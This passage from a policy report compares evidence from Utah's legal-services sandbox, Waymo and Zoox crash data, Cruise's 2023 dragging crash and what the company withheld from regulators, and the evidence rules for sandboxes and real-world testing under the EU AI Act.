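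Experts find errors that clients miss. If sandbox firms made errors in 20% of cases, the low end of the range for lawyers, their 76,216 services would include about 15,000 errors, yet clients made only nine harm-related complaints. It is much easier to believe that clients reported about one error in 1,700 than that the firms were some 1,700 times as accurate as the lawyers in those studies, especially since lawyers delivered about four-fifths of the sandbox's services. Many errors do no harm, which explains some of the gap but surely not all. A firm with 1,000 customers could receive 100 harm-related complaints and still be rated green, so almost any firm would pass.

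Clients know when a lawyer fails to return their calls, but they usually need another lawyer to tell them that the legal work was bad. A mistake that invalidates a will may not be discovered until after the client has died. A tenant whose adviser overlooked a good defence may think the landlord had the better case. One of the three regulated harms is failing to exercise a legal right through ignorance, which clients can hardly report unless they learn about the right.

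Clients also have little to gain from complaining. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns them that the office does not help resolve individual complaints.

The low complaint rate is reasonable evidence against widespread fraud, because if firms had routinely taken money and done nothing, some of those 24,000 clients would surely have objected. It is only weak evidence that the legal work was good.

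In response to criticism that relying on complaints was too passive, the court in 2023 required firms to survey their clients. Firms must ask how likely clients are to recommend the service, along with an open question such as "How did you benefit from using this legal service?", which assumes there was a benefit. Both questions measure satisfaction, and a client may be satisfied with a will that is invalid.

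Audits are better suited to finding bad work, because two Utah lawyers with relevant expertise independently review a firm's files. But the office had completed only three by January 2024. The auditors found no evidence of "material or substantial harm" and rated the services at least satisfactory. Under the audit procedure, however, the firm gathers the 20 files itself. Even if it chose them at random, finding no harm in 20 files would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 14%. The court had also allowed the office to use "secret shoppers", who pose as clients to test a service. Cornett and colleagues report no results from such tests and call the data on quality "extremely limited".

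### How oversight loosened

After 12 months of satisfactory progress, a firm that has completed enough services and passed a compliance review can get an annual licence. High-tier firms, and some moderate-tier ones, must also do well in an audit. Once licensed, a firm reports every six months instead of monthly or quarterly. The court said in March 2023 that 12 firms were eligible.

The required numbers of services would be small samples even if the office found every harm. If clients report only one error in 1,700, a hundred services without a complaint put no useful upper limit on the harm rate.

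The licence keeps firms under supervision and lasts only as long as the pilot. IAALS notes that firms still have no route to permanent permission outside the sandbox, although one was promised in the founding order. The court has thus been more cautious about letting firms leave the sandbox than its thresholds required.

The sandbox also produced no evidence about its most radical option, because the only high-tier firm it authorised withdrew before launching its service. Utah's 76,216 services all came from the low and moderate tiers, so they are not direct evidence for allowing an AI to give legal advice with no lawyer involved.

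### Outside reviews

IAALS is independent of the court, but it published the model Utah based the sandbox on, so its researchers have some reason to want the programme to succeed. They are frank about the poor data, though. They also surveyed firms, and the 35 that replied said they had met 76% of their goals at least as well as expected. That may be useful to firms considering joining the sandbox, but it doesn't help clients choose a firm.

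Jeffrey Eisenberg, a lawyer whom the Utah Association for Justice asked to chair a committee on the sandbox, wrote a more hostile review, *The Sandbox* (2022). He pointed out that only 26 of 47 approved providers were reporting data. Many approved firms had not started work, so this figure is weak evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Cornett and colleagues, 26 firms were offering services in July 2022, and all of them had reported data at least once. Eisenberg's stronger objection was that non-lawyer owners had no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put clients' interests first. The court imposed similar duties the following year. He found that gap by reading the rules, much as Utah's doctors and pharmacists found the flecainide problem by reading the drug list.

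### Narrowing the programme

The court seems to have made its biggest changes to the sandbox for reasons other than the complaint figures. In 2023 it paused new applications and began requiring applicants to show that they would reach people poorly served by the legal market. A law firm that wanted outside investment only to pay for more advertising no longer qualified. In September 2024 the court also required those people to be in Utah, and told the office to identify existing firms that failed this test so that those firms could leave or lose their authorisation. It also excluded for-profit firms that offered immigration services. The main reason it gave was that many low-tier firms were using up staff time without doing much for underserved Utahns.

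The programme shrank. The court had authorised 51 firms by January 2024, but a May 2026 copy of the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* lists only seven participants. Rocket Lawyer, which launched its sandbox services in October 2020, is not among them. Some firms withdrew, and the 2024 rules forced others out. A new $5,000 annual fee may have discouraged more. Under the previous formula, a firm with $100,000 in sandbox revenue would have paid $750.

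When a firm leaves, the office replaces its authorisation papers with a notice of termination or withdrawal, which makes it hard to work out what happened to each firm. A regulator studying the programme would want the papers to stay posted, since firms that left may have had different results from the seven that stayed.

In 2023 the court also moved the office's administration to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body. The Bar pressed for a narrower programme and now runs it day to day, although many of its members compete with sandbox firms. Their concerns about clients may be sincere, and the court still decides which firms to admit. But if the Bar's staff also judge whether those firms are safe, they have a conflict of interest that could bias them against the firms. Critics of the UK sandbox have the opposite worry, that regulators will grow too close to new firms.

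According to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation*, the sandbox is now in "Phase 2" and is authorised until August 2027. The court will then have to decide what to do with it. Papers from the Utah Supreme Court (2026) show that a committee is still considering what rules technology-aided legal practice needs.

### Customers outside the sandboxes

Neither the published UK evaluations nor the Utah ones show how similar customers fared outside the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues had a comparison group of firms, not customers, and measured their funding, survival and patents. For Utah, Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on traditional legal services. The court had told its office to judge risk against the alternatives, but the data to do so were never available.

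The Utah Supreme Court was unusually well placed to get that data because it heads the state's court system. In eviction or protective order cases, it could have compared sandbox clients' results with those of people who hired an ordinary lawyer or represented themselves. The comparison would have been imperfect because the groups would differ in other ways. If a free service had more applicants than it could help, assigning places by lottery would have solved that problem.

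Wills and contracts may not reach a court for years, if ever, but expert reviewers could have judged them without knowing who prepared them. The office charged $2,000 to audit 20 files, or $100 each. At that price, reviewing 200 randomly chosen files from sandbox firms and 200 from ordinary lawyers would have cost $40,000, about a tenth of the office's 2023 budget. If ordinary lawyers made errors in about a fifth of files, a study of that size would probably have detected a difference of 12 percentage points.

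## Driverless-car crash data, exemptions and a suspended permit

Driverless-car data allow the comparison that neither sandbox could provide. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, also publishes how far they drive, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's safety record is probably the strongest that any AI developer has compiled from its own operations, but a company can get a federal exemption for a driverless car without such a record.

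### What a federal exemption requires

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US safety standards for vehicles. Many of these standards assume a human driver, for example by requiring mirrors. A company that wants to sell cars without such equipment needs a temporary exemption, which federal law allows on four grounds. A small manufacturer can claim financial hardship and be exempted for up to three years. Any manufacturer can argue that an exemption would help it test a new safety feature, that it would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or that the standards prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on any of these last three grounds lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest.

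Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, petitioned for an exemption on the ground that its car, which has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, is as safe overall as one that meets the standards. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the petition in March 2026. The exemption that NHTSA (2026) granted in July runs until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, it is the first of its kind for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls.

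The standards cover equipment, so NHTSA could compare the Zoox car's brakes and crash protection with those of an ordinary car. That comparison doesn't show whether the software drives as well as a person. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledged having no performance requirements for a system that replaces a human driver. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said in a Reuters interview carried by Aletihad (2026) that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

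NHTSA therefore attached conditions, including that Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. The agency will issue operating authorisations that may expand as the technology matures, and it can also withdraw the exemption. This is a sensible way to handle a risk that the legal test barely addresses, though how well it works depends on what Zoox must show to get each new authorisation.

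The cap on vehicles also allows more driving than it seems to. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, a full fleet of 5,000 would drive 250 million, nearly as many as Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. A cap on miles would limit the public's exposure more directly.

Waymo's cars have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they comply with the federal standards and need no exemption. Waymo has the best evidence of any company about its driving, but it never had to present that evidence to federal regulators to get an exemption. Zoox, which did need one, had far less public evidence. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 53 reported incidents involving Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024 but could not calculate a crash rate, because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

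NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to get. In August 2025, Zoox received an exemption to demonstrate its cars under a programme that had only recently opened to American-built vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025). In July 2026, NHTSA changed its rules so that a commercial exemption could cover vehicles built before it was granted, and promised a simpler application process. Axios reports that Zoox can now turn its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles into a paid service. The change spares the company from scrapping usable cars, but it also gives developers a reason to build a fleet before asking for permission.

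### What companies must report

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is engaged or within 30 seconds of its use. At first, they had to report almost any physical contact. Companies reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, and others that were struck by a parking-gate arm.

In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes, bringing it closer to the one for police reports. This excludes many trivial incidents, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date may reflect only the new rule. Companies must still report injuries and airbag deployments. The same change removed the ZIP code from the reporting form, which made it harder to compare a crash with others nearby, and NHTSA restored it that September.

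The order still has a large gap because it does not require every company to report its mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, mileage figures were available only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving. Without those figures, regulators can't tell whether ten crashes means one every thousand miles or one every million.

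### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance (95% range 39% to 99%). The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer causing any injury (87% to 99%) and 91% fewer setting off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly worse for Waymo.

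Waymo has since applied the same methods to much more driving. Its online safety data cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance, and in about 182 crashes with any injury, compared with roughly 1,020. These figures include crashes regardless of who caused them.

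The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo also corrects the injury figures for crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes nationally. Correcting for that share means dividing the recorded number by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%.

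That is a big adjustment, and the national estimate may not fit these cities. Without any correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo applies no such correction to airbag crashes, and its rate for those is also 82% lower. Under-reporting therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

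### Adjusting for location

Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Comparing them with a citywide average would make them look worse than they are. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas, finds the human crash rate *r* in each, and weights it by *w*, the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

Adjusted benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

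Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark adjusted for that mix is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Robotaxis with 2.4 injury crashes per million miles would look 50% safer than the adjusted benchmark, but only 14% safer than the citywide average.

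The adjustment is fair in principle, but it can determine how impressive the result looks. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, using police reports from the whole urban area, got about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of that difference. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since their area includes Oakland and other nearby places where Waymo was not driving.

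Comparing Waymo's own injury-crash rates with human rates from police reports is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people often don't report, which lowers the human rates. The two sets of data also cover different years. Even so, Waymo's rate is about 55% lower overall and 47% lower in San Francisco. The choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage much more than whether it has one.

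Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for the time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, when people crash more often, adjusting for it would raise the benchmark and make Waymo's record look better by comparison.

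### Checks by insurers

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. To deal with the trivial crashes in the federal reports, they read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

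They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but with only two crashes there, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

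The result depends heavily on judgement, because the researchers excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. If they had included them all, Waymo's rate would have been higher than the human one. The two rates would be equal if about 140 of the 308 had been wrongly excluded. An error that large is unlikely, because only 16% of the crashes excluded across all companies showed any sign of police involvement.

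Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. Waymo (2024) reported a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The driverless cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, and both injury claims were still open. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* gives 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims as the numbers expected of human drivers over the same distance.

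Unlike crash counts, liability claims largely reflect who was at fault. That helps a regulator estimate how often the software causes harm, but the claims leave out crashes that a better driver might have avoided even though someone else was to blame. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash.

| Source | Miles | Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
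| Waymo's online data | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo's online data | 271.3 million | Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo's online data | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury among those crashes | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
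| Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Injury claim | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |
| Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Property damage claim | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |

The ranges for Waymo's online data and the Swiss Re study are calculated from the counts in the table and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes or claims. They do not cover errors in the benchmark, which could well be larger.

### Objections to the comparison

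Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped. None of these cities gets much snow, and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The human benchmark has the same limits, so the comparison is reasonably fair for the streets it covers, but it is weak evidence about snowy cities or freeways. Waymo also chose where to start, so site selection bias could make its early cities a poor guide to later ones. The reduction in injury crashes already varies between cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

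The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Teoh and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to compare Waymo both with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced a cross-section of current traffic. But a robotaxi ride might replace a trip with a sober professional driver, and then a comparison with the average driver would overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo responds that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for taxis or ride-hailing, or the mileage of unimpaired drivers.

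The Swiss Re study at least accounts for the age of the cars. Compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. That gap is almost as large as the one with all vehicles, so newer safety equipment is not the main explanation.

Injury figures for driverless cars are hard to interpret because many of the cars that crash are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this matters across all companies. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 66% of those involving human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% of those involving driverless cars. The figure for driverless cars with people inside was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its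 injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag result is therefore good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole difference.

Waymo's researchers wrote the main comparisons and had a stake in the result. Journals reviewed the methods and the results up to 56.7 million miles, but the company applies those methods itself in its later updates. The IIHS study is the best answer to the concern about bias because it used a different method and still found a large reduction. It is not fully independent of Waymo, since it relied on the company's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for this kind of study. But the insurers who fund IIHS have little reason to underestimate crashes.

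### What outsiders can reproduce

Waymo publishes its mileage in each city and an identifier for every federal crash report it used, along with how it classified the crash. For each small area, it also publishes its own mileage and the crashes and mileage of human drivers. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the crash rates, change the location adjustment and look up a crash that seems misclassified. Few pilots that companies present to regulators allow that much checking.

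Outsiders cannot check the mileage, which comes from the company. They also cannot reproduce the Swiss Re study without the insurer's private claims data. Waymo's statement that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph relies on its sensor data, so outsiders cannot reproduce that either. A regulator could fill most of these gaps by auditing odometer records and a random sample of sensor logs.

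The federal reports also need careful handling because companies fill them in differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, owned by General Motors, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one other, and might wrongly conclude that Cruise had run no driverless cars.

Companies write the crash descriptions, and many descriptions leave out important facts. Jang used an AI model to classify crashes from their descriptions and compared the results with the reports' tick-box fields. The model classed about 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed as too minor for the police, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were at least partly redacted.

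Jang's study compared the mix of crash types, which outsiders can do without mileage data. It found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car was also much less likely than a human-driven car to have hit the car in front. But a company's cars could have an excellent mix of crash types and still crash far too often, and outsiders would need mileage data to detect that.

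### Why deaths are harder to assess

In 2016 RAND, a research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its death rate at 3/*n*. Setting that equal to the human rate gives:

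*n* = 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo had earlier said they were driving over 4 million miles a week, so the total almost certainly passed 275 million within days. At 4 million a week, it would have reached about 360 million by early December.

That does not settle the matter, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but human benchmarks also include vehicles that somebody else hits. With one death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, or nearly 580 million with two deaths.

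City streets also have a different death rate from the country as a whole. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash over its 50 million miles in the study. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time and at most three about 15% of the time, so a difference of two crashes could decide whether the result looked convincing. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

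The combined figure is useful, because a system that prevented most serious injuries would probably prevent some deaths too. But it is still a surrogate for deaths, and a rare fatal fault could go unnoticed if ordinary crashes fell sharply. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own model of how each crash would have gone.

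RAND also calculated that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate could take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week. A much larger improvement would show up far sooner, so Waymo may not need nearly that many miles. But the comparison pools every version of Waymo's software, so the record may not fully apply to the current version.

### California's permits

In California, a driverless taxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. When Cruise applied, the DMV had separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. To deploy, a company had to describe where and when its cars could operate, summarise its testing, and certify that it was satisfied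 the cars were safe, but it did not have to keep its crash rate below a set limit.

Much therefore depended on the company's knowledge and honesty. But after granting a permit, the DMV could suspend it immediately if it judged the cars unsafe, and could also act if a company misrepresented safety information.

In April 2023 Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting. On 10 August the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service happened less than two months after the vote.

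### The crash of 2 October 2023

A human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

The human driver, who fled, caused the first collision. The dragging was Cruise's fault, because an attentive driver would have known that someone was under the car and would not have moved it. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a crash.

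No crash rate would have revealed this fault beforehand, because it appeared only when the car hit a person and failed to recognise where she was. A million miles might not include one such case. Even afterwards, a table of crashes would count this one once, whether the car had stayed still or dragged her. Cruise could have tested the response directly by simulating collisions that leave a person underneath the car. Simulation is a better way to look for a rare, foreseeable danger than waiting for it to occur on the road.

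### What Cruise told regulators

Senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, 3 October. That day, the company met DMV and NHTSA officials and played them video of the crash. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, so nobody mentioned it. The firm found poor judgement and hostility towards regulators, but not enough evidence that staff had meant to deceive them.

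The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain what they left out. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first crash report to NHTSA or in a fuller one ten days after the crash. It also left the dragging out of its account to the Public Utilities Commission, which did not get the full video for about two weeks.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The later fines were only for what Cruise had failed to disclose.

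| Authority | Date | Action | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to a federal investigation |

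In its settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. Its settlement with NHTSA required the company to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove, figures that outsiders would have needed from the start to judge its safety.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt far more. Cruise stopped all its driverless cars two days after the suspension, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company deciding whether to reveal a bad incident will worry much more about its permit than about a fine. The threat of suspension can therefore deter lying, but it can also tempt a company to hide an incident that might trigger it. Regulators can reduce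 that temptation by treating companies that report incidents promptly and completely more leniently than those that conceal them.

If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might still have suspended the permit until the company fixed the software, but the DMV would have been dealing with a known fault in one system. Because Cruise left out the worst part of the crash, regulators had reason to doubt its other reports too, including the record it had used to argue that its cars were safe.

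The DMV acted far faster than the FDA did with Makena, partly because it could suspend a permit before hearing objections and had video of an obvious failure. But it still needed another agency to tell it what had happened. If permits required companies to give the regulator sensor data and full video after any serious crash, the regulator would not have to depend on the company's account.

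## Evidence required by AI sandbox laws and health-device waivers

California could suspend Cruise's permit within weeks because its rules already gave it that power. Newer programmes for AI vary in whether a regulator can act that quickly and what a developer must show before and after it gets relief from requirements. The European Union has a sandbox law in force, a US senator has proposed another, and the FDA has tried two schemes for health software. None of them sets a numerical pass mark, so the main differences are in who checks the results, who can see them, and what ends the relief.

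### The EU's sandbox plan and exit report

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or decides who qualifies for a loan. Before selling one, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers can carry out many of these assessments themselves.

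Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other countries. The provider and a national authority agree on a plan, and the provider then develops or tests its system under that plan for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes the aim as making sure that systems comply with the law before they reach the market. The EU sandbox is closer to supervised preparation than to a waiver, because the provider must still meet the high-risk requirements when it starts selling the system.

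The relief it does offer is protection from fines. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities may not fine a provider for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, providers remain liable for any damage their experiments cause others. This arrangement is sensible because a company that expects a fine has a reason to hide faults from the authority. But the protection depends on good conduct, so a provider can get it without evidence that its system is safe.

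When the provider leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons. On request, it must also supply "written proof of the activities successfully carried out" (Article 57, as quoted by Blue Note Logic). A regulator's report is better evidence than a developer's, but the provider will usually have run the tests, and Article 57 does not require the report to include a harm rate, a comparison group or a list of failed tests.

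The provider can then use the exit report in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and the outside bodies that certify some systems must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. Read literally, this means they must give the report favourable weight whatever it contains. They would presumably not reward a report full of failures, but the provider can choose not to use one. The European Commission may see an exit report only if the provider agrees, and the report may be published only if both the provider and the authority agree.

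These rules create a risk of reporting bias. A company could test versions of a product in sandboxes in three countries and rely only on the most favorable report. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons from their sandboxes, but a summary might not show how a particular product performed.

An authority can temporarily or permanently suspend testing, or a provider's participation, if no effective mitigation is possible for a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This condition could delay a suspension, because a provider can keep proposing new fixes, much as Makena's owner kept proposing new studies. Article 57 also requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", which may make them reluctant to stop a test.

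The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists safer products for consumers among the main benefits of sandboxes. It cites research on financial technology by the World Bank, which also warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Evidence from finance only weakly supports the safety claim, since the main UK study measured how much money firms raised, not what happened to their customers.

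### Testing on the public outside a sandbox

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, lets providers run real-world tests outside a sandbox if they meet the article's conditions.

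The provider must send the authority a testing plan covering the test's objectives, methods, population and duration. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must normally give informed consent and may leave at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

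These conditions protect people well, but they limit what the results can prove. As in Utah's prescription pilot, good results would reflect the combined performance of the software and its human overseers, so a later request to remove the overseers would need different evidence.

After a serious incident, the provider must notify the authority and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test. The authority can inspect without notice and end a test that breaks the conditions.

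Article 60 also requires the provider to register each test in an EU database. A regulator who receives one excellent result can therefore check for other tests of the same system. The FDA's archive revealed the missing antidepressant trials in the same way. Outsiders normally cannot make this check, because only the authorities and the Commission can see these entries unless the provider consents to publication. The database also omits private tests on stored data.

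### When the developer decides that a system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that they do not apply. The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including marking exams and assessing job applicants. Under Article 6, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

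The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask, but it needs no prior approval and no pilot. This route can be worth more to the developer than anything a sandbox offers.

Software might check a teacher's finished marks and flag essays that look out of line with the rest. Its provider could argue that it only looks for deviations and that the teacher still decides. That is a fair description if teachers reread each flagged essay, but if they change nine out of ten flagged marks without rereading, the software is in effect marking the essays. A short trial could show how teachers use the flags, but Article 6 does not require one.

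Authorities can challenge a wrong classification and fine a provider that used one to evade the rules, but they first have to know that the system exists. The original Act therefore required these providers to register too. A Council of the EU document on the 2026 amendments lists reducing their registration burden among the proposal's measures. That would save small companies some paperwork but make self-assessments harder to find and check.

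### The 2026 changes and the missing detail

The amendments are now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament summary, high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU laws. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than the original deadline. The Commission's AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

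The deadline for opening sandboxes falls only four months before the high-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a provider that wants an exit report to help with its first conformity assessment will have those four months to apply, agree a plan, run its tests and receive the report. Sandboxes that open earlier will help developers far more. The delay to the high-risk duties also makes protection from fines less useful for now, because nobody can fine a provider for breaching duties that do not yet apply.

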